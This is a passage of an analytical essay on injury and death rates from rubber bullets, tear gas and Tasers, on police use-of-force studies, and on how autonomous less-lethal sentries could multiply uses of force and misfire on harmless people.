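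It would be a mistake to read the 3 per cent as the chance that a rubber bullet kills. It is the share of deaths among injured people who appeared in medical studies. The risk per shot is a different quantity:

**deaths per shot = deaths per recorded injury × recorded injuries per shot**

The review gives the share of reported injuries that were fatal, but nobody knows what share of shots lead to a reported injury. If one shot in 100 led to an injury reported in a medical journal, the death rate would be about 270 per million shots. If one in five did, it would be about 5,300 per million. Haar and colleagues say their findings don't allow a precise estimate.

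Even the first factor is unstable. The review was part of a project by the campaign group Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations. Their later update counted at least 2,190 people injured by projectiles at protests since 2015, of whom at least 12 died and 941 had permanent disabilities, according to *As Tear Gas Injures More Than 119,000 People* (2023). The share who died is about a fifth of the earlier figure, while the share with disabilities has almost tripled, from 15 to 43 per cent. Projectiles could hardly have become so much less deadly and so much more disabling at the same time, so it is more likely that the journals reported on different kinds of patients. Eye injuries, for example, rarely kill but often blind, and Chile alone had 460 severe eye injuries in two months of protests in 2019, according to *Psychological Experiences of Ocular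 Trauma and Traumatic Dental Injury Victims*.

Hospital records from the protests after the killing of George Floyd in 2020 differ just as widely. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients treated at one hospital over two days. Eight had severe injuries, including bleeding in the brain and a ruptured testicle, and 78 per cent had been hit in the face or head. In Minneapolis, Kaske, Cramer and colleagues (2021) classed only 4 of 89 patients as severely injured, although 16 had traumatic brain injuries. The Minneapolis figures include people hurt by tear gas, and the two teams defined severity differently. Neither team could say how many rounds the police had fired. Hospital records also miss both minor and serious injuries. People with bruises often stay at home, and one of the Los Angeles patients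 at first blamed a fall because her parents were at the bedside and didn't know she had been protesting.

Hubbs and Klinger came closer to a rate per shot by asking police agencies to report every time officers had fired impact rounds. They received reports of 373 incidents and 969 rounds from 106 agencies, mostly from the late 1990s. Nearly half the incidents involved suicidal people, and officers were shooting mostly at people with weapons, not at protesters. Of the 782 hits with a recorded result, about 82 per cent caused a bruise or an abrasion, 6.5 per cent caused no injury, and about 5 per cent caused a fracture or penetrated the skin.

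Eight people died from the rounds. That is about 1 per cent of the recorded hits, but the survey included every known death in North America and only some of the other incidents, so the true rate must be lower. The researchers contacted 685 agencies that bought these rounds. If all 685 had used them as often as the 106 that replied, there would have been about 2,400 incidents, or one death for every 300 incidents. This is a guess, since agencies that rarely fired the rounds may have been less likely to reply.

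Two more people died because an officer loaded a lethal shell, believing it was less-lethal. A payload limit on a robot could fail the same way.

### Counting shots in Los Angeles

California law requires police to publish how many crowd-control rounds they fire, so the missing number of shots is available for recent protests there. Between 6 and 14 June 2025, Los Angeles police fired 2,431 projectile rounds and 35 canisters of tear gas at people protesting immigration raids. The department recorded 12 injuries from these weapons, according to LAist's *LAPD officers used more than 2,400 crowd control munitions in June*. That is about one recorded injury for every 200 rounds.

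Other counts for the same days are higher. Human Rights Watch (2025) documented 65 people injured by officers from various agencies, and attributed 36 of the cases to the city's police. Some of those injuries came from batons and horses, but if all 36 had come from projectiles, the rate would be one injury for every 68 rounds. More than 280 people contacted the American Civil Liberties Union in the three weeks after 6 June, and most said that officers had injured them. If the city's police had caused all of those injuries, the rate would be about one for every nine rounds. That is certainly too high, because federal agents and sheriff's deputies were also firing. So in one of the best-documented cases anywhere, estimates of injuries per round differ by a factor of about 20.

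The official count is probably the least complete of these. The department recorded six injuries on 8 June, when its officers fired 1,040 projectiles at a crowd of about 6,000, The Independent (2025) reported. That leaves six injuries in its count for the other days, yet court documents identify more than a dozen people hit by less-lethal rounds between 9 and 14 June, at least four of whom went to hospital, according to LAist. The department's statement, *Law Enforcement-Related Injury in Central Division* (2025), describes an officer firing one 40-millimetre foam round at a man who had broken through a police line. He was admitted to hospital with an injury to the back of his head.

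The number of projectiles is also uncertain. LAist's *LAPD is barred from using some crowd control weapons* reports that police fired more than 600 shells that month, each releasing five rubber bullets. If the official total of 2,431 rounds counts each shell once, officers fired about 4,800 projectiles, and the risk per projectile is about half the risk per round.

The police chief, Jim McDonnell, called his officers' use of these weapons targeted and proportional, and said 52 officers had needed medical treatment. His critics think much of the firing broke the department's own rules. That dispute matters for judging the officers but doesn't change the number of people injured per round.

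Physicians for Human Rights' *Misuse of Crowd-Control Weapons in the United States* used videos, photographs and news reports to verify 412 cases in which officers misused crowd-control weapons at American immigration protests between June 2025 and May 2026. People had visible or self-reported injuries in 119 of them, or 29 per cent. The study could overstate the ordinary risk of these weapons, because it includes only clear misuse, such as shots at the head or gas in enclosed spaces. It could also understate the injuries in those cases, because a video doesn't show hearing loss or damaged lungs. More than 40 per cent of the cases were in Los Angeles County, according to CALÓ News. The city's police replied that they would not call any use of force excessive based on an outside report.

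### Tear gas and pepper spray

Irritants usually hurt each person less than projectiles do, but reach more people. A companion review, *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017), covers 5,131 injured people from 31 studies. Two of them died and 58 had permanent disabilities. About three-quarters of the injuries were minor, such as watering eyes and sore throats, and 8.7 per cent were severe.

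One study strongly affects these averages. It included about 3,700 people who had contacted a poison-control system after exposure to pepper spray, none of whom died or had a lasting disability. These people had probably received much smaller doses than prisoners gassed in their cells. Of the injuries from CS, the usual tear gas, 27.9 per cent were severe, compared with 6 per cent of those from pepper spray. The reviewers could not say whether CS is more dangerous, because the studies covered such different situations.

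Dose seems to matter more than anything else about the gas itself. One of the two people who died was a man in Bahrain who stopped breathing after a tear gas round went off inside his home. In a crowded detention centre in Hong Kong, CS injured all 184 people in the study, and the researchers suspected that the injuries were worse because people had no way out. Some American military trainees needed intensive care after breathing CS on a humid day and then exercising hard. Safety limits based on brief outdoor exposure would not have protected any of these people.

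Canisters can also injure people by hitting them. Seven of the studies recorded 231 such injuries, 27 per cent of them severe. The other death in the review, in Nepal, was from a head injury caused by a canister. Canister impacts also caused 18 of the 58 permanent disabilities, including lost limbs and eyes.

The review can't give a risk per exposure because hardly anyone counted the total number of people exposed. It also leaves out people who died in crowds fleeing gas, whose deaths resulted from the weapon's effect but not from poisoning. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights put the number of people injured by irritants at protests since 2015 at more than 119,000.

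### What better aim could change

Advocates of military robots expect them to shoot more accurately than soldiers. Hubbs and Klinger's records list where about 770 rounds landed and what each one did, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy would help. The table below counts fractures, penetrating wounds and deaths as serious injuries.

| Part of the body | Hits | Serious injuries | Share of hits |
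|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| Chest | 146 | 17 | 12% |
| Arms | 115 | 7 | 6% |
| Abdomen | 254 | 11 | 4% |
| Legs and buttocks | 140 | 3 | 2% |
| Back and groin | 90 | 1 | 1% |

About 6 per cent of all the hits caused a serious injury. More than half of the rounds hit the chest or abdomen, and five of the six deaths in these records came from hits to the chest. If every round had hit the legs or buttocks and done the same damage as the rounds that did, the serious injury rate would have been about 2 per cent, preventing around two-thirds of the serious injuries. It might also have prevented all the deaths, but by the rule of three, 140 hits without a death are still consistent with a death rate as high as about 2 per cent.

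A real robot would do worse than this. People run, crouch and turn, and a round aimed at the thigh can hit the face of someone who ducks. Nobody can accurately aim rounds that scatter several projectiles. These rounds caused 82 per cent of the projectile injuries in the medical literature and 96 per cent of the eye injuries, Scott Reynhout of Physicians for Human Rights told LAist. Los Angeles officers are supposed to bounce them off the ground in front of the target, which adds more randomness. A robot's steadier aim would help much only if it fired accurate, single-projectile rounds.

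Distance is easier for a machine to control. Some projectiles are about as deadly as live ammunition at close range and too inaccurate at long range, according to INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2023). A robot with a rangefinder could fire only at the safer distances in between, whereas an officer has to guess the distance. But nobody has established those safer distances very well. In Hubbs and Klinger's data, 12 per cent of hits from under 10 feet caused a serious injury, compared with about 7 per cent between 10 and 40 feet. The figure was 12 per cent again beyond 50 feet, but from only 34 hits. Haar and colleagues found that the recommended distances vary widely between manufacturers and countries.

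Better aim does little to reduce the risk from a target's poor health. One of the eight people killed by impact rounds was a 61-year-old woman who weighed about 50 kilograms. A single plastic round fired from about nine feet away broke her rib, which pierced her heart and a lung. A robot with a camera might have detected that she was small and too close, but a camera cannot detect a diseased heart or cocaine in someone's blood. Better aim can also keep a gas canister from hitting anyone, but it cannot control how much gas people breathe.

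Officers sometimes fire these weapons at one person many times. In Hubbs and Klinger's records, officers used a Taser 22 times on one man and then fired 13 impact rounds at him, and he died weeks later from a hit to the throat. Another man died 18 months after officers fired more than 100 rounds at him from less than 20 feet. A robot could count its rounds exactly and stop after the second or third, but only if its designers set a limit.

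Under the most favourable estimate here, serious injuries fall from 6 to 2 per cent of hits. Even then, the robot would seriously injure as many people as the officers would have if it hit about three times as many.

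## Whether less-lethal weapons lead to more use of force

Nobody knows how often a robot with sponge rounds would fire, but many police departments recorded their use of force before and after they introduced Tasers. Those records are the best available evidence on whether people use force more often when they have a safer weapon.

### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

A less-lethal weapon can replace more harmful force (substitution). If an officer uses a Taser on a man with a knife instead of shooting him, the man will probably live. Officers can also start using the weapon in situations they used to handle with milder force or none (expansion), as when an officer shocks a drunk man instead of taking ten minutes to talk him into the car.

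*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) uses a simple model to explain why officers may use Tasers in place of both guns and milder methods. An officer making an arrest considers how long each option would take and how likely it is to injure either person or lead to disciplinary action. Without a Taser, the officer talks to people who barely resist, wrestles with those who resist more, and draws a gun on the most dangerous. A Taser is less likely to kill than a gun, so the officer may prefer it in some dangerous cases. It is also safer for the officer than wrestling and quicker than talking, so the officer may prefer it in some mild cases too. Critics call the habit of using it too early "lazy cop syndrome". *Revenge Effects and Electronic Control Weapons* (Vaughn, Greene and Klinger, 2023) uses the term "revenge effects" for the unintended consequences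 of such technology.

Whether the weapon saves lives depends on how much expansion comes with each shooting it prevents:

**uses that one avoided shooting can offset = harm per shooting ÷ harm per less-lethal use**

Suppose a shooting kills half the time and a less-lethal use kills once in 500. Each avoided shooting then prevents half a death on average, and 250 less-lethal uses cause half a death. The weapon saves lives overall if officers use it fewer than 250 times for every shooting it prevents. If it prevents no shootings and replaces nothing else dangerous, every extra use adds risk.

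A rate of one death per 500 uses is close to the pessimistic estimate for Tasers from Bozeman's study, 1 in 600. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, each avoided shooting could offset the expected deaths from 5,000 uses.

Counting serious injuries as well as deaths changes the answer, especially for projectiles. Almost everyone hit by a bullet is seriously injured or killed. At the 0.25 per cent rate of serious injury in Bozeman's study, about 400 shocks would cancel the benefit of avoiding one bullet wound. At the 6 per cent rate in Hubbs and Klinger's records, only about 17 hits with bean bags and similar rounds would do so. Use of force can therefore grow much less with a projectile-armed sentry than with a Taser-armed one before total serious harm rises.

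### The City of London trial

Crime, staffing and record-keeping all change from year to year, so an increase in use of force after a department buys Tasers may have nothing to do with the Tasers. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the Tasers at random. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues ran such a trial with the City of London Police, which covers the capital's financial district (*The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, 2019).

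Between June 2016 and June 2017, the researchers randomly assigned an officer with a Taser to 400 front-line shifts and compared them with 400 shifts without one. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents in that time, according to the University of Cambridge, where Ariel works. Compared with officers on the shifts without Tasers, officers carrying them used force 48 per cent more often, and colleagues working alongside them without one used force 19 per cent more often. The increase across the whole police force was 23 per cent.

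Almost none of this extra force came from the Tasers, which officers drew nine times in the year and fired twice. The trial also counted physical restraint, handcuffing and irritant spray as force, so carrying a Taser seems to have led officers to use other kinds of force more often.

Ariel and colleagues attribute this to the "weapons effect", the idea that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz first demonstrated it in a 1967 laboratory experiment in which people gave electric shocks while a rifle was in the room, and Ariel counts 78 replications since. In his account, some suspects see the Taser as a threat and become hostile, and the officers respond with more force. The proposed remedy is to hide the Tasers. The City force said it would look into changing the holster or moving the weapon.

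There is some evidence that suspects started the confrontations. Injuries to suspects did not increase on the Taser shifts, and the public made five complaints about officers on those shifts, compared with nine on the others. If officers with Tasers had become rougher, both figures should have gone up. There were six assaults on officers on the Taser shifts and three on the others, but this is weak evidence, because nine assaults would split at least this unevenly about half the time even if Tasers had no effect.

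The trial can't rule out that the officers changed too. An officer with a Taser may be more willing to step into a fight, or more careful to record every use of force while researchers are watching. Ariel acknowledges that the trial doesn't show how people made their decisions. Concealing the Tasers would help to settle this. If officers carrying hidden Tasers still used more force, the cause would have to lie with the officers, because suspects can't react to a weapon they don't see.

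The City is also an unusual place to police, because its force handles economic crime for the whole country, gives priority to terrorism and patrols a business district. Handcuffs could account for much of the increase. In England and Wales, handcuffing makes up half of all recorded force, and about two-thirds of handcuffing involves people who don't resist, according to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025). If most of the 48 per cent increase were handcuffing, it would add little to deaths and serious injuries.

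Officers on the shifts without Tasers were unarmed, so the trial also cannot show whether Tasers replace guns. It is a better guide to what happens when someone puts an armed robot where there was no weapon before. The weapons effect depends on the person who sees the weapon, so a visible gun turret might provoke people in the same way whether a person or a machine controls it.

### Chicago gives Tasers to patrol officers

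Officers in Chicago carry guns, so Tasers there could replace shootings. Until March 2010 the city gave Tasers only to sergeants and the officers who train recruits. It then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every patrol car.

Ba and Grogger obtained police reports on 36,112 uses of force from 2005 to 2015, including 733 that involved guns. They compared the change among patrol officers with the change among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout:

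**effect of Tasers = change among patrol officers − change among sergeants**

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. If crime rose in 2010, it should have affected both groups, so subtracting the sergeants' change from the patrol officers' change removes that effect. Patrol officers' total use of force rose by 0.53 incidents per 100 officers a month, from 2.59 to 3.12, while the sergeants' rose by 0.25, from 1.62 to 1.87. The estimated effect of the Tasers is the remaining 0.28, or about 11 per cent of the patrol officers' original rate.

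Patrol officers used to call a sergeant when they wanted a Taser, which made the sergeants' early figures look high. Ba and Grogger therefore used only the incidents that sergeants had handled without patrol officers.

The table below gives their estimates of how Tasers changed the monthly number of incidents per 100 patrol officers, with each incident classified by the most serious force used. "Minor" force means holds, "intermediate" includes pepper spray and dogs, and "major" includes punches, kicks and batons.

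| Force used | Incidents before March 2010 | Effect, 2010 to 2012 | Effect after retraining in 2012 | Share of incidents that injured the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.11 | 10% |
| Minor | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.10 | 12% |
| Intermediate | 1.65 | −0.14 | −0.52 | 22% |
| Taser | 0.02 | +0.52 | +0.51 | 37% |
| Major | 0.45 | −0.02 | −0.14 | 41% |
| Firearm | 0.05 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 58% |
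| All | 2.59 | +0.28 | −0.37 | 26% |

In the first two and a half years, Tasers added more uses of force than they replaced. Patrol officers went from almost never using Tasers to using them in 0.55 incidents per 100 officers a month, while most other kinds of force fell only slightly. The evidence for an overall increase is fairly weak, because an increase this large could arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

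In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and required every officer to qualify on it. By then the manufacturer had added material to its training on risks to the heart, especially vulnerable people, and officers' legal liability for excessive force. Patrol officers' use of Tasers fell by half, to 0.26 incidents per 100 officers a month. Ba and Grogger estimate that after these changes Tasers replaced both milder and harsher force and reduced total force by 0.37 incidents per 100 officers a month, or 14 per cent of the patrol officers' original rate.

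There is some reason to doubt the estimated 14 per cent fall. Patrol officers used force at almost the same rate after the retraining as before they had Tasers (2.63 incidents against 2.59). The estimated fall comes from comparing them with sergeants, whose use of force rose by a quarter over the same period. Ba and Grogger assume that patrol officers would have followed the same trend without Tasers. The two groups had moved in parallel before 2010, which supports the assumption. But if something specific to sergeants caused their increase, the retraining only returned patrol officers to about their earlier rate.

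Police injuries fell, both per incident and, after the retraining, in total. Injuries to civilians did not change measurably in either period, which the table helps to explain. Tasers injured suspects in 37 per cent of incidents, more often than pepper spray and other intermediate force but slightly less often than batons and fists, and they mostly replaced the kinds of force that injure less often. Multiplying each change in the table by the injury rate for that type of force implies that the number of incidents with an injured suspect should have risen by roughly a fifth between 2010 and 2012 and hardly changed after the retraining. Ba and Grogger's direct estimates show a smaller rise and then a fall, both too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

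Chicago withheld details of how severe the injuries were, so a bruise from a fall counts the same as a bullet wound in its figures. The number of injured people did not change, but the figures can't show whether deaths and serious injuries did.

### What Chicago can prove about shootings

Ba and Grogger found no evidence that Tasers reduced the use of firearms, and a later version of the study, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, reached the same conclusion. Police departments that buy Tasers hoping to reduce shootings should take this seriously, but they shouldn't read too much into it, because even a small fall in shootings would have been enough to outweigh the extra Taser use.

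Patrol officers had about 0.5 more Taser incidents per 100 officers a month. If one avoided shooting offsets 250 Taser uses, a fall of only 0.002 shootings per 100 officers a month would offset the increase, which is about 4 per cent of the original rate of 0.05. The fall needed would be somewhat larger because many police shots miss, so a firearm incident probably kills less than half the time.

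The study was far too imprecise to detect such a change. After the retraining, the estimated effect on firearm incidents was a fall of 0.016, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.043 to a rise of 0.011. The data are therefore compatible with Tasers preventing most shootings by patrol officers, or preventing none and adding to the risk. Even in a city with 733 firearm incidents in 11 years, shootings are too rare to answer the question the break-even calculation depends on.

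### Injury rates can fall while injuries rise

Other studies are more favourable to electrical weapons. Nielsen and colleagues found four that compared injuries to suspects before and after police adopted the weapons, or between agencies with and without them. Three of the four found 30 to 78 per cent fewer injuries with the weapons. One of the three, by MacDonald and colleagues, covered 24,380 incidents.

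Most research on less-lethal weapons measures injuries per incident, as Ba and Grogger point out, and that rate can fall when police use force more often, even if no fewer people are hurt. Suppose a department uses force 100 times a year and injures 30 people. It then buys Tasers and uses them on another 100 people, whom officers would previously only have talked to, and injures 10 of them. The injury rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent, while the number of people injured rises from 30 to 40.

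If officers use force 43 per cent more often, a 30 per cent fall in the injury rate per incident no longer reduces total injuries. Officers would have to use force about four and a half times as often to cancel out a 78 per cent fall, so more frequent use of force is unlikely to account for all of a fall that large.

Use of force has risen in some police departments after they adopted Tasers. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 use-of-force incidents in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007. With that 74 per cent increase, the injury rate per incident would have had to fall by 43 per cent to keep the number of injured people constant. Police in Orlando, Florida, also used force much more often after they got Tasers. In Austin, Texas, the number fell, although it is unclear whether the department was counting incidents or the officers involved in them. The researchers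 who reported these numbers did not claim that Tasers caused the changes, and rising crime could explain the increases.

The number of officers who carry the weapon may also matter. *Taser Devices* (Podratsky 2022), an undergraduate thesis, compared 18 large American police departments from 2000 to 2019. Departments that gave Tasers only to selected officers had 38 per cent fewer officer injuries from unarmed assaults. Departments that later equipped every patrol officer lost this benefit and ended with a 7 per cent increase, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. The thesis did not measure injuries to suspects, but its results fit the idea that officers use a weapon less selectively when it is widely available.

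The fourth study in Nielsen's group, Lee and colleagues (2009), had the opposite result from the other three. It found that sudden deaths in custody were 6.4 times as common in the first year after police forces adopted Tasers as before. The measure excludes deaths from lethal force, so it can count people who died after a shock but not people who lived because an officer didn't shoot them.

A large relative increase in a rare event may still be a small number of events. Suppose a group of cities went from one such death a year to 6.4. Avoiding 11 shootings a year would offset the extra 5.4 deaths if half of those shootings would have been fatal. Nielsen and colleagues rated the study as low quality, and its figure covers only one year, so it is unclear whether deaths stayed high. Dismissing the result would still be unwise, because trials on healthy volunteers could easily miss such deaths.

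### When a Taser replaces a gun

The clearest evidence that officers use less-lethal weapons in place of guns comes from a training exercise. Sousa and colleagues (2010) randomly gave Tasers to 32 police officers and left another 32 with their usual weapons, then put both groups through simulated confrontations. When the suspect posed a potentially deadly threat, 17 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of those with Tasers. Nobody could die in the exercise, so officers may have taken more chances with the Taser than they would on the street.

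Taylor and colleagues (2009) compared real police agencies and found no significant effect on firearm use. Their study seems to have included only about 100 incidents with guns, so it had the same problem as the Chicago study to a greater degree.

Court rulings allow a much larger comparison. American appeals courts, whose rulings each bind the police in several states, have changed their rules at different times on when using a Taser is excessive force. Monroe, Hatz and Eck (2025), in *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force*, compared the number of people police shot dead before and after these changes, using the same difference-in-differences approach as the Chicago study. Fatal shootings increased after a court restricted Taser use more tightly.

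This is the best evidence that access to Tasers prevents some deaths. But there are only about a dozen regional appeals courts, so the result depends on a small number of changes, and other events in those states at the same time may have affected it. The result also comes from police losing some access to a weapon they already rely on. Officers who have spent years using Tasers may be out of practice at calming people down or restraining them by hand, so taking Tasers away could do more harm than never introducing them.

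A third source is what officers say about their choices. The sociologist Michael Sierra-Arévalo spent about 1,020 hours with police in three large American cities and conducted 108 interviews. In *Technological Innovation and Police Officers' Understanding and Use of Force* (2018), he describes several cases in which a Taser seems to have saved someone from being shot. One officer had his finger on the trigger as a mentally ill man reached under his shirt. The officer's partner fired a Taser, and the man turned out to be holding a wallet. "I had the green light to kill somebody and I didn't," the officer recalled. Another officer was aiming at a man with a knife when he noticed a girl in a minivan directly behind the man, so he told a colleague to use a Taser instead.

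Such stories probably overstate the number of avoided shootings. A third officer, who had no Taser, described pointing his gun at an 18-year-old who was holding a knife and demanding to be shot. The young man put the knife down after his sister arrived and talked to him. If the officer had used a Taser, he would probably have remembered it as preventing a shooting. If only one in five of the shootings that officers believe they avoided would otherwise have happened, each reported case offsets 50 Taser uses instead of 250.

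The same officers also described an expansion in the use of force. Some point the Taser's red laser dot at a person to make them obey, which leaves no mark. One officer did this to a passenger in a stopped car because the man was fidgeting, then handcuffed him. The police found no weapon. Sierra-Arévalo notes that this could be either a milder threat than pointing a gun or an unnecessary threat.

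Officers did more harm in other cases. A newly qualified officer mistook a patient from a mental health care home for an assault suspect. The patient, who had schizophrenia and autism, ran away, and the officer fired his Taser twice and tackled him onto the road. In another city, three inexperienced officers fired their Tasers four times at a distressed man in a shop, then pepper-sprayed him and held him down. A former internal affairs investigator there asked one young officer why he hadn't taken hold of the person, and the officer answered that this would have put him at more risk.

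That answer fits Ba and Grogger's model, in which the officer's own safety is one of the costs. It also limits how far the police evidence applies to robots, which cannot be injured and so have less reason than officers to use a shock instead of a physical hold. On the other hand, a sentry that cannot hold or persuade anyone may have no milder option, and would then fire whenever its software classifies a situation as needing force.

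### National figures up to 2026

National statistics cover far more people than any study, but they have no comparison group. Sierra-Arévalo reports that the number of American police agencies providing Tasers grew from 500 in 2000 to more than 17,000 in 2013. Police killings nevertheless rose for several years up to 2024. According to Campaign Zero (2026), a police reform group, they fell by 5 per cent in 2025, to at least 1,314. Tasers haven't ended police killings, though the total might have been higher without them.

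A rise in police use of force isn't necessarily caused by less-lethal weapons. Police in Northern Ireland recorded 22,827 uses of force in the year to March 2026, up 20 per cent from the previous year, according to PSNI's *Use of Force by the Police in Northern Ireland* (2026). Their use of Tasers and plastic baton rounds fell over the same period, so greater reliance on those weapons did not drive the increase.

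In England and Wales, the number of reports involving Tasers doubled between the years ending March 2018 and March 2021, and has been stable since. The Home Office attributes the rise to more trained officers, more Tasers and better recording. Having more Tasers and more officers trained to use them could lead police to use force more often, but it could also lead them to use Tasers in place of other kinds of force, and the two effects cannot be separated in the statistics. There is some sign of restraint. Officers noted that the person had a weapon in 65 per cent of reports involving Tasers or baton rounds, and they discharged the Taser in only 8 per cent of cases where they recorded how they had used it.

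Officers filed 2,557 reports of discharging a Taser in the year to March 2025. If one avoided shooting offsets 250 uses, Tasers would have had to prevent about ten shootings that year to save more lives than they took, ignoring any batons or fists they replaced. Officers recorded firing a gun only four times that year, so Tasers would have had to prevent more than two-thirds of the shootings that would otherwise have happened. That may be unrealistic in a country where most police don't carry guns. But if a Taser kills one person in 10,000 instead of one in 500, preventing a single shooting every two years would be enough.

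## What changes when a machine decides whom to incapacitate

The officers in the Taser studies could use force only where they were present, and each use took time and exposed them to some risk of injury or punishment. A machine that fires by itself has none of these limits. Autonomy therefore affects how often a weapon fires and whom it hits.

### More machines and longer hours

The number of uses in a deployment depends on four things:

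**number of uses = machines × hours on duty × people met per hour × chance of firing at each person**

Suppose a soldier guards the depot gate for 12 hours a day, meets 10 people an hour and uses force against one person in 10,000. The soldier meets 43,800 people a year and uses force about four times. Ten autonomous sentries working day and night, each meeting 10 people an hour, meet 876,000 people a year. If they use force at the same rate, they do so about 88 times a year.

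Force rises twentyfold here even though the software fires no more readily than the soldier. Some of the increase is force that soldiers would have used if the army had enough of them to cover the whole fence. The rest is used on people who would never have met a guard.

Armies and schools can deploy many machines like this because machines cost less than people. Lin-Greenberg (2022) notes in *Wargame of Drones* that an uncrewed Predator drone costs just over $4 million, while a crewed plane with similar cameras and sensors costs $17 million. Blad (2026) reported in Education Week that a Florida high school with 1,700 students planned to install 39 drones that can confront a gunman, or about one for every 44 students. A school could hardly post 39 armed guards.

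Each of those drones needs a pilot, so no more can act at once than there are pilots on duty. Requiring a person to approve every shot limits any weapon in the same way, though people rarely describe the requirement as a cap on total use. Full autonomy removes the cap, which was part of its appeal to Canning.

A machine may also be more likely than a human operator to fire at any given person, because an autonomous sponge round takes up nobody's time and endangers no operator, and it may be unclear whom to punish for a bad shot.

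### Accurate software that mostly hits harmless people

Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a sentry and 10 of them are armed. The software detects 99 per cent of the armed people and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. It then incapacitates

**armed people: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10**

**harmless people: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100**

If a sentry's software hits 99% of armed people and 0.1% of everyone else, then in a crowd of 100,000 with 10 armed people, it would hit about 10 armed people and 100 harmless ones. Only about one in 11 of the people it hits would be armed, because armed people are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else outweighs them. If 1,000 people in the crowd were armed, the same software would hit 990 armed people and 99 harmless ones. A sentry that works well on a battlefield could therefore do badly at a protest.

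Impact rounds would seriously injure about six of the 100 harmless people, at the 6 per cent rate in Hubbs and Klinger's records. Electric shocks would seriously injure one harmless person for every four crowds of this size, at the 0.25 per cent rate in Bozeman's study.

The errors would fall repeatedly on the same people and groups. A farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle might set off the sentry every morning, and every sentry running the same software would make the same mistake. An average can also hide large differences between groups. If the software wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of a minority of 10,000 people and 0.055 per cent of the other 90,000, the overall rate is about 0.1 per cent, but the minority suffers about half of the mistakes.

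An operator who checked the 110 alarms before anything fired could probably rule out most of the harmless people as targets. Checking that many alarms is a small job, so the case for full autonomy here rests on the need for speed or a broken radio link, not on a shortage of staff.

### Why cheap mistakes lead to more of them

The software gives each person a score, and the sentry fires at anyone whose score is above a cut-off. Designers choose the error rate by setting that cut-off. If they lower it, the sentry fires at more armed people and more harmless ones.

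The table shows this trade-off for the crowd of 100,000. It assumes that the scores of armed people and of harmless people follow bell curves of the same width. The 99 per cent and 0.1 per cent figures set the distance between the curves, and moving the cut-off gives the other rows.

| Harmless people wrongly flagged | Harmless people hit | Armed people hit | Extra harmless people hit per extra armed person, compared with the row above |
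|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 8.75 | |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.55 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.90 | 260 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.99 | 10,000 |

A designer should lower the cut-off only if stopping one more armed person is worth the extra mistakes. With rifle bullets, few people would accept shooting 11 harmless people to stop one more armed one, so the designer would stay in the top row. A designer who thinks a mistaken sponge round is 1/500 as serious as letting an armed person through would accept 260 mistakes to stop one more armed person. The sentry then moves to the third row, where it hits 100 times as many harmless people as the rifle sentry.

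The rifle sentry would hit about 10 people and kill or seriously injure nearly all of them, including one harmless person. The sponge-round sentry in the third row would seriously injure six or seven people, which is slightly better overall, but six of them would be harmless. In the bottom row, the sponge-round sentry would seriously injure about 60. Electric shocks would cause far fewer serious injuries, about 2.5 even in the bottom row.

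These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how designers of real weapons set their cut-offs. But a designer who sincerely believes the weapon is nearly harmless will choose the looser cut-off just by weighing harms against benefits, and the more they underestimate the harm per use, the looser it will be.

### The nearest real weapons

No weapon known to be in service seems to combine less-lethal ammunition with full autonomy. In the closest systems, people still decide when to fire, although machines do more and more of the tasks surrounding that decision.

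A soldier operating one of the turrets in the West Bank picks a person in the crowd and can lock the gun onto part of that person's body, according to the chief executive of Smart Shooter, which built the turrets at the Al Arub camp. Software then calculates wind, distance and speed before the gun fires. The army told reporters that this lets soldiers aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid bystanders. Residents said that the guns fire without warning. The Los Angeles Times reported that Kamel abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, described almost nightly clashes in which the gun shot tear gas up and down the hill, "even faster than the soldiers". No count of rounds or injuries seems to be public, so we can't tell from these accounts whether the turrets do less harm than soldiers on foot.

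The same newspaper noted that South Korea has used remote-controlled guns along its border with North Korea. The best-known model, the SGR-A1, is built around a machine gun, so it is a precedent for automated guarding more than for less-lethal force. Writers have long disagreed about whether it could fire without a human command, and there seems to be no public record of it shooting anyone.

In 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers and station them in schools and other likely targets. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, had imagined a drone that would launch automatically when a microphone detected gunfire, according to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*. If the Taser failed, the drone could ram the attacker, Fortune (2022) reported. Axon described the drone as remotely operated, so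 a person would have decided when to fire. But the company also wanted cameras with "human and AI monitoring" to identify threats before anyone fired a shot, AI News reported.

Axon's own ethics board had recently voted 8 to 4 against a much smaller trial, in which police would have used the drone only in situations where it might prevent an officer from shooting someone. Nine of the 12 members resigned within days of the schools announcement. They objected to placing the drones in advance and surrounding possible targets with cameras that stream live video (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022). Smith argued that the drone might save lives and that the public should discuss the idea, but Axon halted the project, according to PBS. Axon later bought a company that makes military drones, The Markup (2023) reported.

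The Taser drone never went into service, so it provides no evidence about injuries, but it does show how quickly a plan can grow. Within weeks, before the company had a finished product, the plan went from replacing police bullets in a few emergencies to permanently installing the drones in schools.

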